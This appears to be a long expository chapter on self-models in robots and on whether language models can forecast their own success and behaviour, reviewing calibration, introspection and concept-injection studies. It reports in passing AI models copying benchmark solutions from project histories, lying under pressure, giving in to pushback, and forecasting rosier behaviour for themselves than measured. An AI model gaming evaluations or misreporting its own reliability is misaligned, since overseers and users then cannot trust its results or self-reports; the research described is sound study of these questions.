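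In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023; published in a journal in 2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. They collected 12,000 images of an arm in different postures, with the joint angles for each, and used 10,000 of them to train the self-model, a network that predicted the arm's outline in each image. Since the outline depends on where the arm is in space, the network learned the arm's three-dimensional shape without depth measurements. Using this self-model, a real arm followed a spiral through the air and moved around obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied. When they swapped in a bent link, the predicted outline no longer matched the camera image, but retraining the network on new images restored the match.

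The robot had more help than the comparison with a person at a mirror suggests. Hu and colleagues painted the arm black and blue and placed it against a plain background. The program used the known directions in which the first two joints turn, so it didn't have to discover the whole mechanism. The researchers had no direct measurement of the arm's real shape, so they measured accuracy by comparing outlines, but two different shapes can have the same outline from one side.

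Soft robots are harder to model than rigid ones because they have no fixed joints whose angles would describe their shape. MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* describes a system that learns how each visible point on a robot moves in response to its motors. During training, the robot moves at random while several cameras record it. Afterward, the system needs only one camera and can correct the robot's movements about 12 times a second.

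### A blend of damaged bodies

The 2006 robot kept 15 candidate models and finally chose one. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues, 2026) describes a soft robot wrist that instead blends a fixed set of 30 models. The wrist has six flexible plastic cylinders, each with a lattice of thin links, and it estimates the forces on it from how far the cylinders have bent. Cutting a link makes the cylinder bend further under the same force, so the estimate becomes wrong.

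The lattice makes damage easy to describe. The researchers list 54 places where they might cut or melt a cylinder, so they can write its condition as 54 zeros and ones. A network trained on intact and damaged cylinders compresses this list into three numbers, z, and a second network predicts forces from z and the cylinder's posture p. The program selects 30 values of z that represent different kinds of damage. For a newly damaged cylinder, it then predicts

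force = a₁W(p, z₁) + a₂W(p, z₂) + … + a₃₀W(p, z₃₀),

where W is the second network. Only the weights a₁ to a₃₀ have to change after an accident, and a program can fit them with ordinary least squares. For the whole wrist, this took 60 seconds of data and less than five seconds of computing.

The researchers tested the wrist on the end of a robot arm that had to slide along a curved surface by touch alone. The undamaged wrist stayed in contact for 85% of the path. After the researchers burned one cylinder and cut another, the wrist lost contact and failed. With the new weights, it again stayed in contact for 85% of the path, averaged over three attempts. The method also handles repaired cylinders, which were about 9% stiffer or softer than the originals after being glued.

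The speed depends on about six hours of data that Avtges and colleagues had already collected from cylinders in various conditions. The wrist also needs a known force, such as a reference mass, to fit its new weights. The arm did all the moving in this task and the wrist served only as a sensor, so the result is about how quickly a robot can correct its sense of touch. It doesn't answer Koos and colleagues' objection that a robot may not need to know what broke to find a new way to move. But Avtges and colleagues point out that a robot can't learn what forces it is feeling from a method that only finds a new way to move.

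### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

A robot needs more than a prediction of where its arm will go to judge whether it can do an errand. SayCan, a system that Google researchers presented in 2022, judged whether a robot could carry out each skill on a list, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". When somebody asked for help, a language model estimated how likely each skill was to be a useful next step. A second program, which had learned from practice, estimated the chance that the robot would succeed at each skill from where it was. The robot multiplied the two numbers for each skill, carried out the skill with the highest product, and repeated the process for the next step.

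Suppose someone has spilled a drink. The language model gives "use the vacuum cleaner" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. The robot has only a 0.05 chance of successfully using the vacuum cleaner, but a 0.9 chance of finding a sponge. Multiplying each score by the chance of success gives 0.03 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot looks for the sponge. If it had used the language model's scores alone, it would have chosen the vacuum cleaner and almost certainly failed.

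McCarthy's two-stage theory treats these questions separately, but SayCan multiplies the two scores, so a high one can make up for a low one. A skill that is very useful but unlikely to succeed (0.9 × 0.3) gets the same result as one that is less useful but likely to succeed (0.3 × 0.9). Treating them as equal may be reasonable when a failed attempt only wastes time. It is less reasonable when the robot might drop a glass, because neither score reflects how bad a failure would be.

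The second number also measures a narrower kind of ability than the 1969 definition does. A robot may be strong enough to open a drawer and able to reach it, so that some series of motor commands would work, and still get a low number because it has had little practice with drawers. This narrower ability is the right one for the language model to use, since the model can only pick from the list of skills and doesn't control the motors. In effect, the designers divided the robot into the language model, which chooses, and the skills, which are its options. The robot compared scores for the next step without predicting the situation each skill would lead to, much like the program that plays the move with the highest stored score.

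Many newer robots use a single network that takes in camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands directly. This removes the need for a fixed list of skills, but it also removes the separate estimate of success. A designer who wants the robot to turn down tasks it can't do has to get that estimate another way, perhaps by asking a language model how likely the robot is to succeed.

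### A model of the body without the planner

Nearly all these self-models describe the robot's body and leave out the program that decides how to move it. The network that Chen and colleagues trained takes joint angles as given, without information about which angles the planner will choose. This omission helps with planning because it avoids the five-and-ten problem, as the delivery robot's time estimates do.

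But some of what a robot can do depends on its planner. The planner that used Chen and colleagues' self-model took 7.4 seconds on average to find a path around the block. If a parcel is about to fall off a shelf, some series of motor commands might catch it, and the self-model could confirm that those commands would put the arm in the right place. But the robot couldn't catch the parcel, because the parcel would hit the floor before the planner finished. To predict this, the robot would need a record of how long its planning takes. An engineer could easily add one, but the robot wouldn't learn its planning time by watching its arm.

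T-Resilience comes closer to modeling the robot's own reasoning, because it estimates when the robot's predictions will be wrong. This estimate and the disagreement among the 2006 robot's candidate self-models both measure how far the robot should trust its self-model, but neither describes how the robot chooses.

Lipson told Columbia Engineering that self-modelling is "a primitive form of self-awareness", though trivial compared with that of humans. Minsky found two parts in people's self-models, one for the body and one for goals, and these robots have only the first. A robot can use a bodily self-model to work out that its elbow would hit the pipe on the upper path, but not whether it would still choose the lower path if its owner were in a hurry. Kwiatkowski and Lipson were exploring in 2019 whether robots could model their own minds as well as their bodies, according to Evarts.

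## Whether language models know which tasks they can do

The definition of ability based on cutting a machine's output lines puts almost no limit on what a language model can do. The model's output is text. If a programming problem has a solution, some sequence of characters is that solution, so in this sense the model can solve the problem. But someone deciding whether to give it the job needs to know how likely the model is to find the solution when it tries.

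Researchers test whether a language model knows which tasks it can do by asking it, before it attempts each task, for the probability that it will succeed. They then compare these estimates with the results. A model is well calibrated if it succeeds at about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. It is overconfident if its average estimate is higher than its success rate.

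Discrimination is a separate skill, the ability of a model to tell the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen solved task a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

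Suppose a model gives four tasks estimates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and solves the first and third. Its average estimate is 75% and it solved half the tasks, so it is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The solved task has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs of a solved and a failed task, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 25 points from every estimate would remove the overconfidence without changing the AUROC. Estimates of 50% for all four tasks would also remove the overconfidence, but they would be useless for choosing among the tasks.

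Asking a language model whether it knows something goes back to Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. They also trained models to estimate, before proposing an answer, the probability that they knew it. These estimates rose when the prompt included a relevant document or a hint, as they should, because the extra information improves the model's chances of answering correctly. The models could partly predict what they knew on new kinds of task, but their estimates there were poorly calibrated.

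### Contracts that cost a dollar to fail

Unlike a model that answers a question in one step, a model that works as an agent has to decide whether to take on a job at all. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studied that decision in three experiments with GPT and Claude models. The first two experiments also included Llama models.

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The researchers asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each task, and separately had it attempt the task. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though the prompt warned that wrongly predicting success would have serious consequences. Most models were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those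 they would fail. More capable Claude models tended to be better at this than weaker ones and were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, the models received nine contracts in a row. Completing a contract earned a dollar, failing one cost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. If p is the chance of success, accepting is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1

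dollars on average, so a model that wants to maximise its profit should accept whenever p is above 50%. Now suppose it gives a 70% chance to contracts of which it can complete only 40%. It expects to earn 40 cents on each and accepts, but it loses 20 cents on each. The rule is correct, and the inflated estimate turns it into a way to lose money. If all the model's estimates are 30 points too high, it will accept everything with a real chance above 20% and lose on every contract between 20% and 50%.

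Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so a model that accepted every contract would break even. A perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Each model could see its earlier contracts and the results of those it had accepted.

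GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts from the fifth one on, and its profit rose because it had become more selective. Its estimates had fallen only a little, and it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. For example, a model that accepts half the contracts and completes 65% of those makes 15 cents per contract offered, even if its estimates are still too high. Every model's average estimate remained above 50% on the ninth contract.

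The researchers also checked whether the models' decisions fitted their estimates. A rational agent should accept contracts above some threshold and decline those below it, though the threshold may depend on how much money it has. For each model and each level of profit, the best-fitting threshold matched nearly all the decisions. From these thresholds, they worked out how each model valued money. At the threshold p, accepting and declining are equally good, so

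p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w),

where u(w) is the value of having w dollars. Suppose a model with no money has a threshold of 60%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −1.5, so a lost dollar weighs one and a half times as much as a dollar gained. All the models were risk-averse in this way. The instructions may explain part of that, because they told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing.

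Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models were approximately rational given their estimates. Part of their evidence was that, in their analysis, every model always preferred more money to less. But the equation guarantees this result for any thresholds strictly between 0 and 100%, so the test couldn't have failed. The consistent thresholds do support the conclusion, although each model wrote its estimate and then its decision on one line, and could have made the decision fit the estimate. It is less clear that such estimates guide a model's choices when nobody asks for them.

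In the third experiment, ten models attempted 499 longer tasks that involved fixing bugs in real software. After every tool call, such as reading a file or running a command, the model estimated its chance of succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Sonnet models' discrimination improved at first, because their estimates rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It then fell below its starting level as their estimates slowly rose on tasks they would fail. Models with hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

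### Before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a model attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test that requires changes to several files of a software project. A second copy estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the project but not run or change anything. Afterwards, it also saw the proposed solution.

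| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast before | Average forecast after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, even though the models had more information afterward. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. For GPT, the 95% interval for the AUROC before the work is 0.50 to 0.75, which overlaps heavily with the interval after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the task required the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. The forecasting model identified this risk beforehand and estimated a 45% chance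 of success. After reading a tidy solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more for failed solutions than for successful ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. For GPT, they fell equally for both, so the instruction made the reviewer more pessimistic but no better at telling the two apart. A simple statistical correction of GPT's original estimates produced much better calibration without a search for bugs.

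When the second copy judged the work partway through, its confidence usually fell. Claude's average estimate dropped from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, which is below its real success rate. But the estimates fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones, so the drop was little help in predicting failure. Barkan and colleagues, however, had found that the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked. This difference may be because Barkan and colleagues had models judge their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate copy look for signs of confusion.

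Agents also overestimate their chances of success midway through other long tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports an average confidence of 77% at the halfway point, but the agents succeeded only 31% of the time. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65%.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

Not all models are overconfident. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to estimate their chances of success on 93 easier software repairs. Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident, with an average estimate of 93% and a success rate of 81%. GPT-5.2 had the same success rate, but its average estimate was only 63%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average estimate was the closest, at 76% compared with a success rate of 77%.

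GPT-5.2 may have been predicting how well it would do with fewer tools than it actually had. The prompt contained a description of the task and a question about one attempt, but the recorded results came from runs in which the models could test and revise their work. A model's chance of success depends on its tools, so it can't forecast well without information about which ones it will have.

Fradkin and Krishnan used the estimates to simulate auctions, in which each model offered to do a task for the lowest price at which it expected to break even. Failure carried a $2 penalty. Ignoring the small cost of computing, a model with a chance p of success should bid

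2(1 − p) / p

dollars. At 63%, the bid is about $1.17, and at 81% it is about 47 cents. The buyer's maximum price was never more than a dollar, so GPT-5.2's low estimates priced it out of most of the auctions. It won 5% of them and earned less than a cent per task, when perfect knowledge of which tasks it could solve would have earned it 38.5 cents. Gemini won 85% and made the most money, because its overconfidence did little harm on tasks that it usually solved.

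Gemini's average forecast was slightly higher on the tasks it solved 22% of the time than on those it solved 81% of the time. The two experiments used different prompts, but a forecast that stays near the top of the scale will be too high on hard tasks and nearly right on easy ones.

Some newer models do lower their estimates when tasks get harder. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested one large and two small models on two sets of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands into a computer. The large model, GLM-5.2, was overconfident by 13 points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. The small models were overconfident by 22 to 41 points. All three gave lower estimates on the harder set, but their success rates fell slightly more.

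The researchers ran each task 32 times, which measures a model's chance of success much better than a single attempt. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small model Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts and Qwen in none. On another task, Qwen predicted 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. The estimates sometimes reflect the particular model's ability, but sometimes they may reflect only how easy the task sounds.

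### Asking about effort instead

It may also be better to ask models about something other than confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models answer questions from 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and the effort the answer had required. High effort ratings predicted failure, and ratings of effort or ability usually distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better than confidence did. Effort ratings worked best for tasks that required reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence were more informative for recalling facts.

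Using the best scale for each model raised the AUROC by about 7 to 10 points out of 100. That overstates what a user would gain, because the researchers picked the best scale after seeing the results. But effort also added the most information when they combined it with confidence, and that result doesn't depend on choosing the best scale for each model.

The models gave most of these ratings after answering, when it was too late to decline the task. In a smaller test, they could decline hard questions after considering one of the scales. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 35% after considering its confidence and 39% after considering the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash barely improved, from 52.4% to 53.0%. It chose poorly which questions to decline, even though its ratings partly predicted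 which ones it would get wrong.

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models with 36 people. In one test, a model answers a difficult question and then says whether it knows how to solve it. It scores a point if it says yes and its answer was right, or says no and its answer was wrong. The researchers counted this test as part of self-awareness. They counted matching confidence to accuracy as part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. The lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 18% on metacognition and 51% on self-awareness.

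The gap in self-awareness between models and people is hard to interpret. The researchers left two of the four self-awareness tests out of the human comparison and set people's score at 100% on a third, recognising one's own writing. On the remaining test, a model that gets nearly every question wrong can score well by always saying no. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

### When the grader is wrong

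A model can look overconfident because a benchmark marks its correct solution as wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Kaddour and colleagues used, are broken. Good solutions can fail because some tests require details missing from the instructions, or because some instructions are misleading or incomplete. Other tests check too little, so incomplete solutions pass.

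If 30 of the 100 tasks in the experiment were broken, we can work out how much this could affect the results. Dropping the broken tasks and assuming that every recorded success was on one of the other 70 gives the highest possible success rate on sound tasks. A more extreme calculation assumes that the model solved all 30 broken tasks but the tests marked every solution as a failure.

| Model | Forecast after the work | Recorded success | Highest possible success on the 70 sound tasks | Success if it really solved all 30 broken tasks |
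|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 31% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 39% | 57% |

The forecasts are too high in every case, assuming the average forecast was about the same for the 70 sound tasks. But in the extreme case, the gap for Claude is only four points, and it would disappear if 34 tasks were broken, the share that OpenAI's human reviewers found.

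That case is very unlikely. It requires that every broken task caused a correct solution to be marked wrong, though the models may have failed some of these tasks for ordinary reasons. It also ignores the tests that check too little, which make models look less overconfident than they are. This was the fault reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Copying is another source of false successes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the research firm Artificial Analysis found some models taking solutions from the projects' histories.

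Other tests also provide evidence of overconfidence, although some have their own problems. Barkan and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified for their longer tasks, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that models have increasingly seen its contents in training. The contract experiment may also contain faulty tasks, because it used tasks that every model failed, and these are more likely to be faulty. But a contract paid only if the code passed the tests, so a model whose work was repeatedly rejected had reason to lower its forecast, even if the rejections were unfair.

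Grading errors may be a bigger problem for the results on discrimination. If a model correctly gives a task a high estimate but the test wrongly fails its solution, that task counts against the model in comparisons with solved tasks. Random errors like this pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so the models in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment may distinguish between tasks somewhat better than their scores suggest.

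### Correcting the estimates

The simplest remedy is to tell a model how it has done before. Fradkin and Krishnan added the model's success rate and average confidence on other tasks to the prompt, which cut the average calibration error from 0.107 to 0.062. To calculate that error, researchers group similar estimates and average the gaps between each group's average estimate and its success rate, giving larger groups more weight. Profits in the simulated auctions hardly changed, because the models still couldn't judge individual tasks well enough.

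A separate program can also adjust the estimates. In *Agora* (2026), where several models bid for tasks, adjustment reduced one Grok model's calibration error from 0.222 to 0.023. Lowering all of a model's estimates without changing their order can't improve its discrimination, but it can improve the choice between models. Without adjustment, a model with an estimate of 90% and a true success rate of 60% will be chosen over a better-calibrated model with an estimate of 70%.

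Training can change the estimates themselves. As *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains, a model that earns a reward only for correct answers has an incentive to guess when it is uncertain. Researchers can instead reward its stated confidence c with a formula such as

1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Suppose its real chance of success is 30%. If it says 30%, its average reward is 0.79, and if it says 90%, its average reward is 0.43. No other estimate earns more on average than the true probability. Formulas with this property are called proper scoring rules.

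*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models keep giving confidence estimates within a narrow range throughout this kind of training. A model can't learn the value of an estimate it never tries. Training the models first on examples that covered the whole range improved both calibration and discrimination across five training methods.

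Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used a proper scoring rule to train a small agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation. At each step, the agent chose an action and stated its chance of eventually completing the task. It attempted each task six times, and the training rewarded estimates that matched the final results. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Its ability to distinguish attempts that would succeed from those that would fail improved much less in the first few steps of an attempt, by 0.05 to 0.10 in AUROC. Hathidara trained each version only once, so some differences between versions may be due to chance.

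Repeated attempts at the same tasks showed what the agent had learned. From its first step, it could often recognise which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Recognising tasks it will fail is enough for an agent to decide which jobs to accept, but to decide when to abandon a job and start again, it needs to tell whether the current attempt is likely to succeed.

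## Whether language models know what they would do

A language model may give a wrong answer even when it could give the right one. Suppose it answers a chemistry question correctly, the user insists that another option is right, and the model switches. It could have kept its first answer, but it would not keep it under that pressure. The delivery robot's sentences "I can take the tunnel" and "I will take the bridge" differ in the same way. A model that estimates its chance of solving a problem is judging what it could do, but someone who plans to rely on it also needs to know what it would do.

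The simplest way to find out whether a language model knows what it would do is to ask it. But a true answer doesn't show that the model has privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that an outside observer with the same evidence would lack. A model that says it sometimes gives in to insistent users may only be repeating what its training data contained about AI assistants in general. A test for privileged access therefore has to include an outside observer.

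### Predicting one's own next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models know facts about themselves by introspection. By their definition, a model M1 does if it reports a fact about itself correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, doesn't. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" probably doesn't count as introspection, because the model's training data or prompt is likely to contain it.

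The researchers asked models about short answers they would give. For example, a model might have to say, without writing out any reasoning, whether it would continue the sequence 1, 4, 6 with an even or an odd number. In a separate conversation, they gave it the sequence and recorded how it continued. They fine-tuned (further trained) one model, M1, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and another, M2, on the same number of examples of M1's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of prompt.

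Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. General ability can't explain these results, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. With more data, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, still below Llama's 48.5%.

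Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples included no forecasts. On prompts where GPT-4o now answered differently, its forecasts matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

They suggested that the models simulate themselves, computing their answer internally and then reporting the property they were asked about. The delivery robot could do something similar by running its planner and reporting the result before it moves. Self-simulation would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a long response or the main character of a story they would write, since they can't compute a long text internally before answering.

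The ability also depended on training. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and GPT-4o was right only 32.6% of the time. Even after training, Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether hints or objections would sway Llama. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 76.5% of the time.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another explanation for the main result. Two models that learned from different data may differ in ways that let each predict itself better than the other can, without any introspection. Later comparisons have had mixed results. For *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models on claims about how they would behave in counterfactual cases, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Evaluating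 and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also reports no consistent advantage for a model explaining its own behaviour. Model size may partly explain the missing advantage, since Binder and colleagues found an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points for GPT-3.5, the weakest model they tested.

By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour better than explanations from other models do, even when the other models are stronger. Seeing their own written reasoning may have helped some models, but the advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't produce any. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise claims that leading models have privileged access to information about themselves, though the ability didn't transfer easily between tasks.

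### Describing what training put in

Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of risky or cautious decisions. The examples never described the general tendency, but the models could then report whether they favored risk or caution. Another model, which had learned to write insecure code, produced the statement "The code I write is insecure."

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended the method to numerical preferences. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos that differed in five respects, such as floor space and ceiling height. Each respect i had a random weight wᵢ between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher total

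w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where xᵢ is the option's score in that respect. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without revealing the weights. They then had the models make new choices for each character, estimated the weights behind those choices, and asked the models in separate conversations to state the weights they were using.

The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 that they had no linear relation. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4o reached 0.10, so common sense about condos explains little of the result. When the researchers trained the models to report the weights of some characters, the correlations for the other characters rose to about 0.75. The highest correlation found for people describing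 their own choices is about 0.80.

These descriptions are good, but they may not involve privileged access. An observer who had seen Macbeth's 50 choices could also estimate his weights, so the model's report needn't count as introspection by Binder and colleagues' definition. Betley's result has the same limitation, since anyone who read the risky decisions in the training data could tell they were risky. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledged that fine-tuning a model on choices might also teach it to describe them without introspection.

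They also tested characters who had not appeared in the fine-tuning, so the models had to supply the preferences themselves. For these characters, training in self-report raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. The training therefore carried over to new decisions, but the preferences were no longer random, so another model might have guessed them.

### Noticing a planted concept

A model's description of its internal state could be accurate without depending on that state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for that dependence by changing the state and checking whether the description changed. He recorded a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, as it prepared to talk about a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern that represented the concept. He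 then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the word, because it could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the models in public use claimed to detect one. The same injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain its success.

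The model still usually failed. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Lindsey could check whether a model had noticed an injection and named it correctly, but could not check the rest of its description, such as a claim that the thought felt intrusive.

In another of his experiments, on intention, the researchers inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply, and the model later called it an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations from before that point, it accepted the word as intended. Its report therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as introspection requires. But the model had not chosen the word in either case, so a report can depend on an internal state and still be wrong about who made the choice.

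Other researchers have questioned how much introspection these detections involve. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026). The models could often tell that something was unusual but not identify the concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel found that models couldn't reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of their input. The models may be detecting anomalies of any kind.

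Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied a simpler task. The model, OLMo 3 32B, read nine numbered sentences, and the researchers disturbed its activations during one of them. In the most favourable setting, the fully pretrained model identified that sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the model's activations, was right 99.1% of the time. A probe was right 37.2% of the time even in an untrained network with random weights, so a disturbance leaves a trace that spreads through the network without any learned ability to introspect. The model's success may require only reading a simple signal, although Rubin and colleagues didn't show that the model uses the same trace as the probe.

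### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

None of these experiments tested whether an ordinary model, without special training, can say how it tends to behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine behavioural evaluations. These covered demographic bias, giving in to pushback, lying under pressure, misuse of tools and similar conduct, along with a test of knowledge. They evaluated six small or medium-sized models and three leading ones, running each leading model with and without reasoning, for 12 entries in total.

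Each evaluation has several conditions. In the pushback test, each condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject. Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 ways of forecasting these rates, scoring each by the correlation between forecasts and behaviour. A model that gives in more often on law than on algebra therefore gets credit for forecasting that difference. Llama 3.3 70B forecast 0% for every subject, so it got no credit.

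The average correlations were low, and removing the model from the question didn't lower them:

| Information given | Model forecasts its own behaviour | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when the question is about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28 when a separate model reads the same record |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 when the question is about AI agents in general |

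The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, but it gives no evidence of an advantage from asking a model about itself. Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's forecasts from the exact items with every model's behaviour. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models. The average measured behaviour of the other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, at 0.53, but using it requires testing those models.

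Low correlations could also come from poor measurements. If a model gives in on 6 of 20 questions, its measured rate is 30%, but its long-run rate might be 20% or 40%. So even a perfect forecaster of long-run rates would miss some measured rates by chance. For each model and evaluation, Blandfort and Pawar estimated the highest correlation such a forecaster could expect, called the noise ceiling. They dropped cases with a ceiling below about 0.71. In the remaining cases, the median forecast from the exact items had a correlation only 27% as high as its ceiling.

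They also estimated how much there was for a model to know about itself in particular. If r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models, and c is the noise ceiling, the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model is

1 − (r/c)².

With r = 0.72 and c = 0.9, for example, the share is 0.36. The share was about 0.04 for the knowledge test, because models find the same subjects hard, so a failure of self-knowledge there means little. It was about 0.97 for a test in which the model acts as an airline agent and customers press it to break company policy. Models differed greatly on that test, yet their forecasts based on the exact items reached only 0.11. This failure is also hard to interpret, because the test had only seven conditions and the models saw only the opening of each long conversation.

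Larger models did not do detectably better. On four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation for the leading models' self-reports was only 0.02 higher than for the smaller models', with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

### Why "I would not" is weak evidence

Models forecast more favorable results for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they forecast for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were given only a description, and 9 points lower when they were given the exact items. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they forecast slightly higher rates for themselves.

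One reason is that models tend to answer "Would you?" with a policy, while they more often answer the question about AI agents with an estimate of frequency. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72% of the forecasts about "you" were exactly zero, compared with 49% for an otherwise identical question about AI agents. A reply such as "I would not" may state what the model treats as right, much as a person who hasn't decided what he will do answers by thinking about what he should do.

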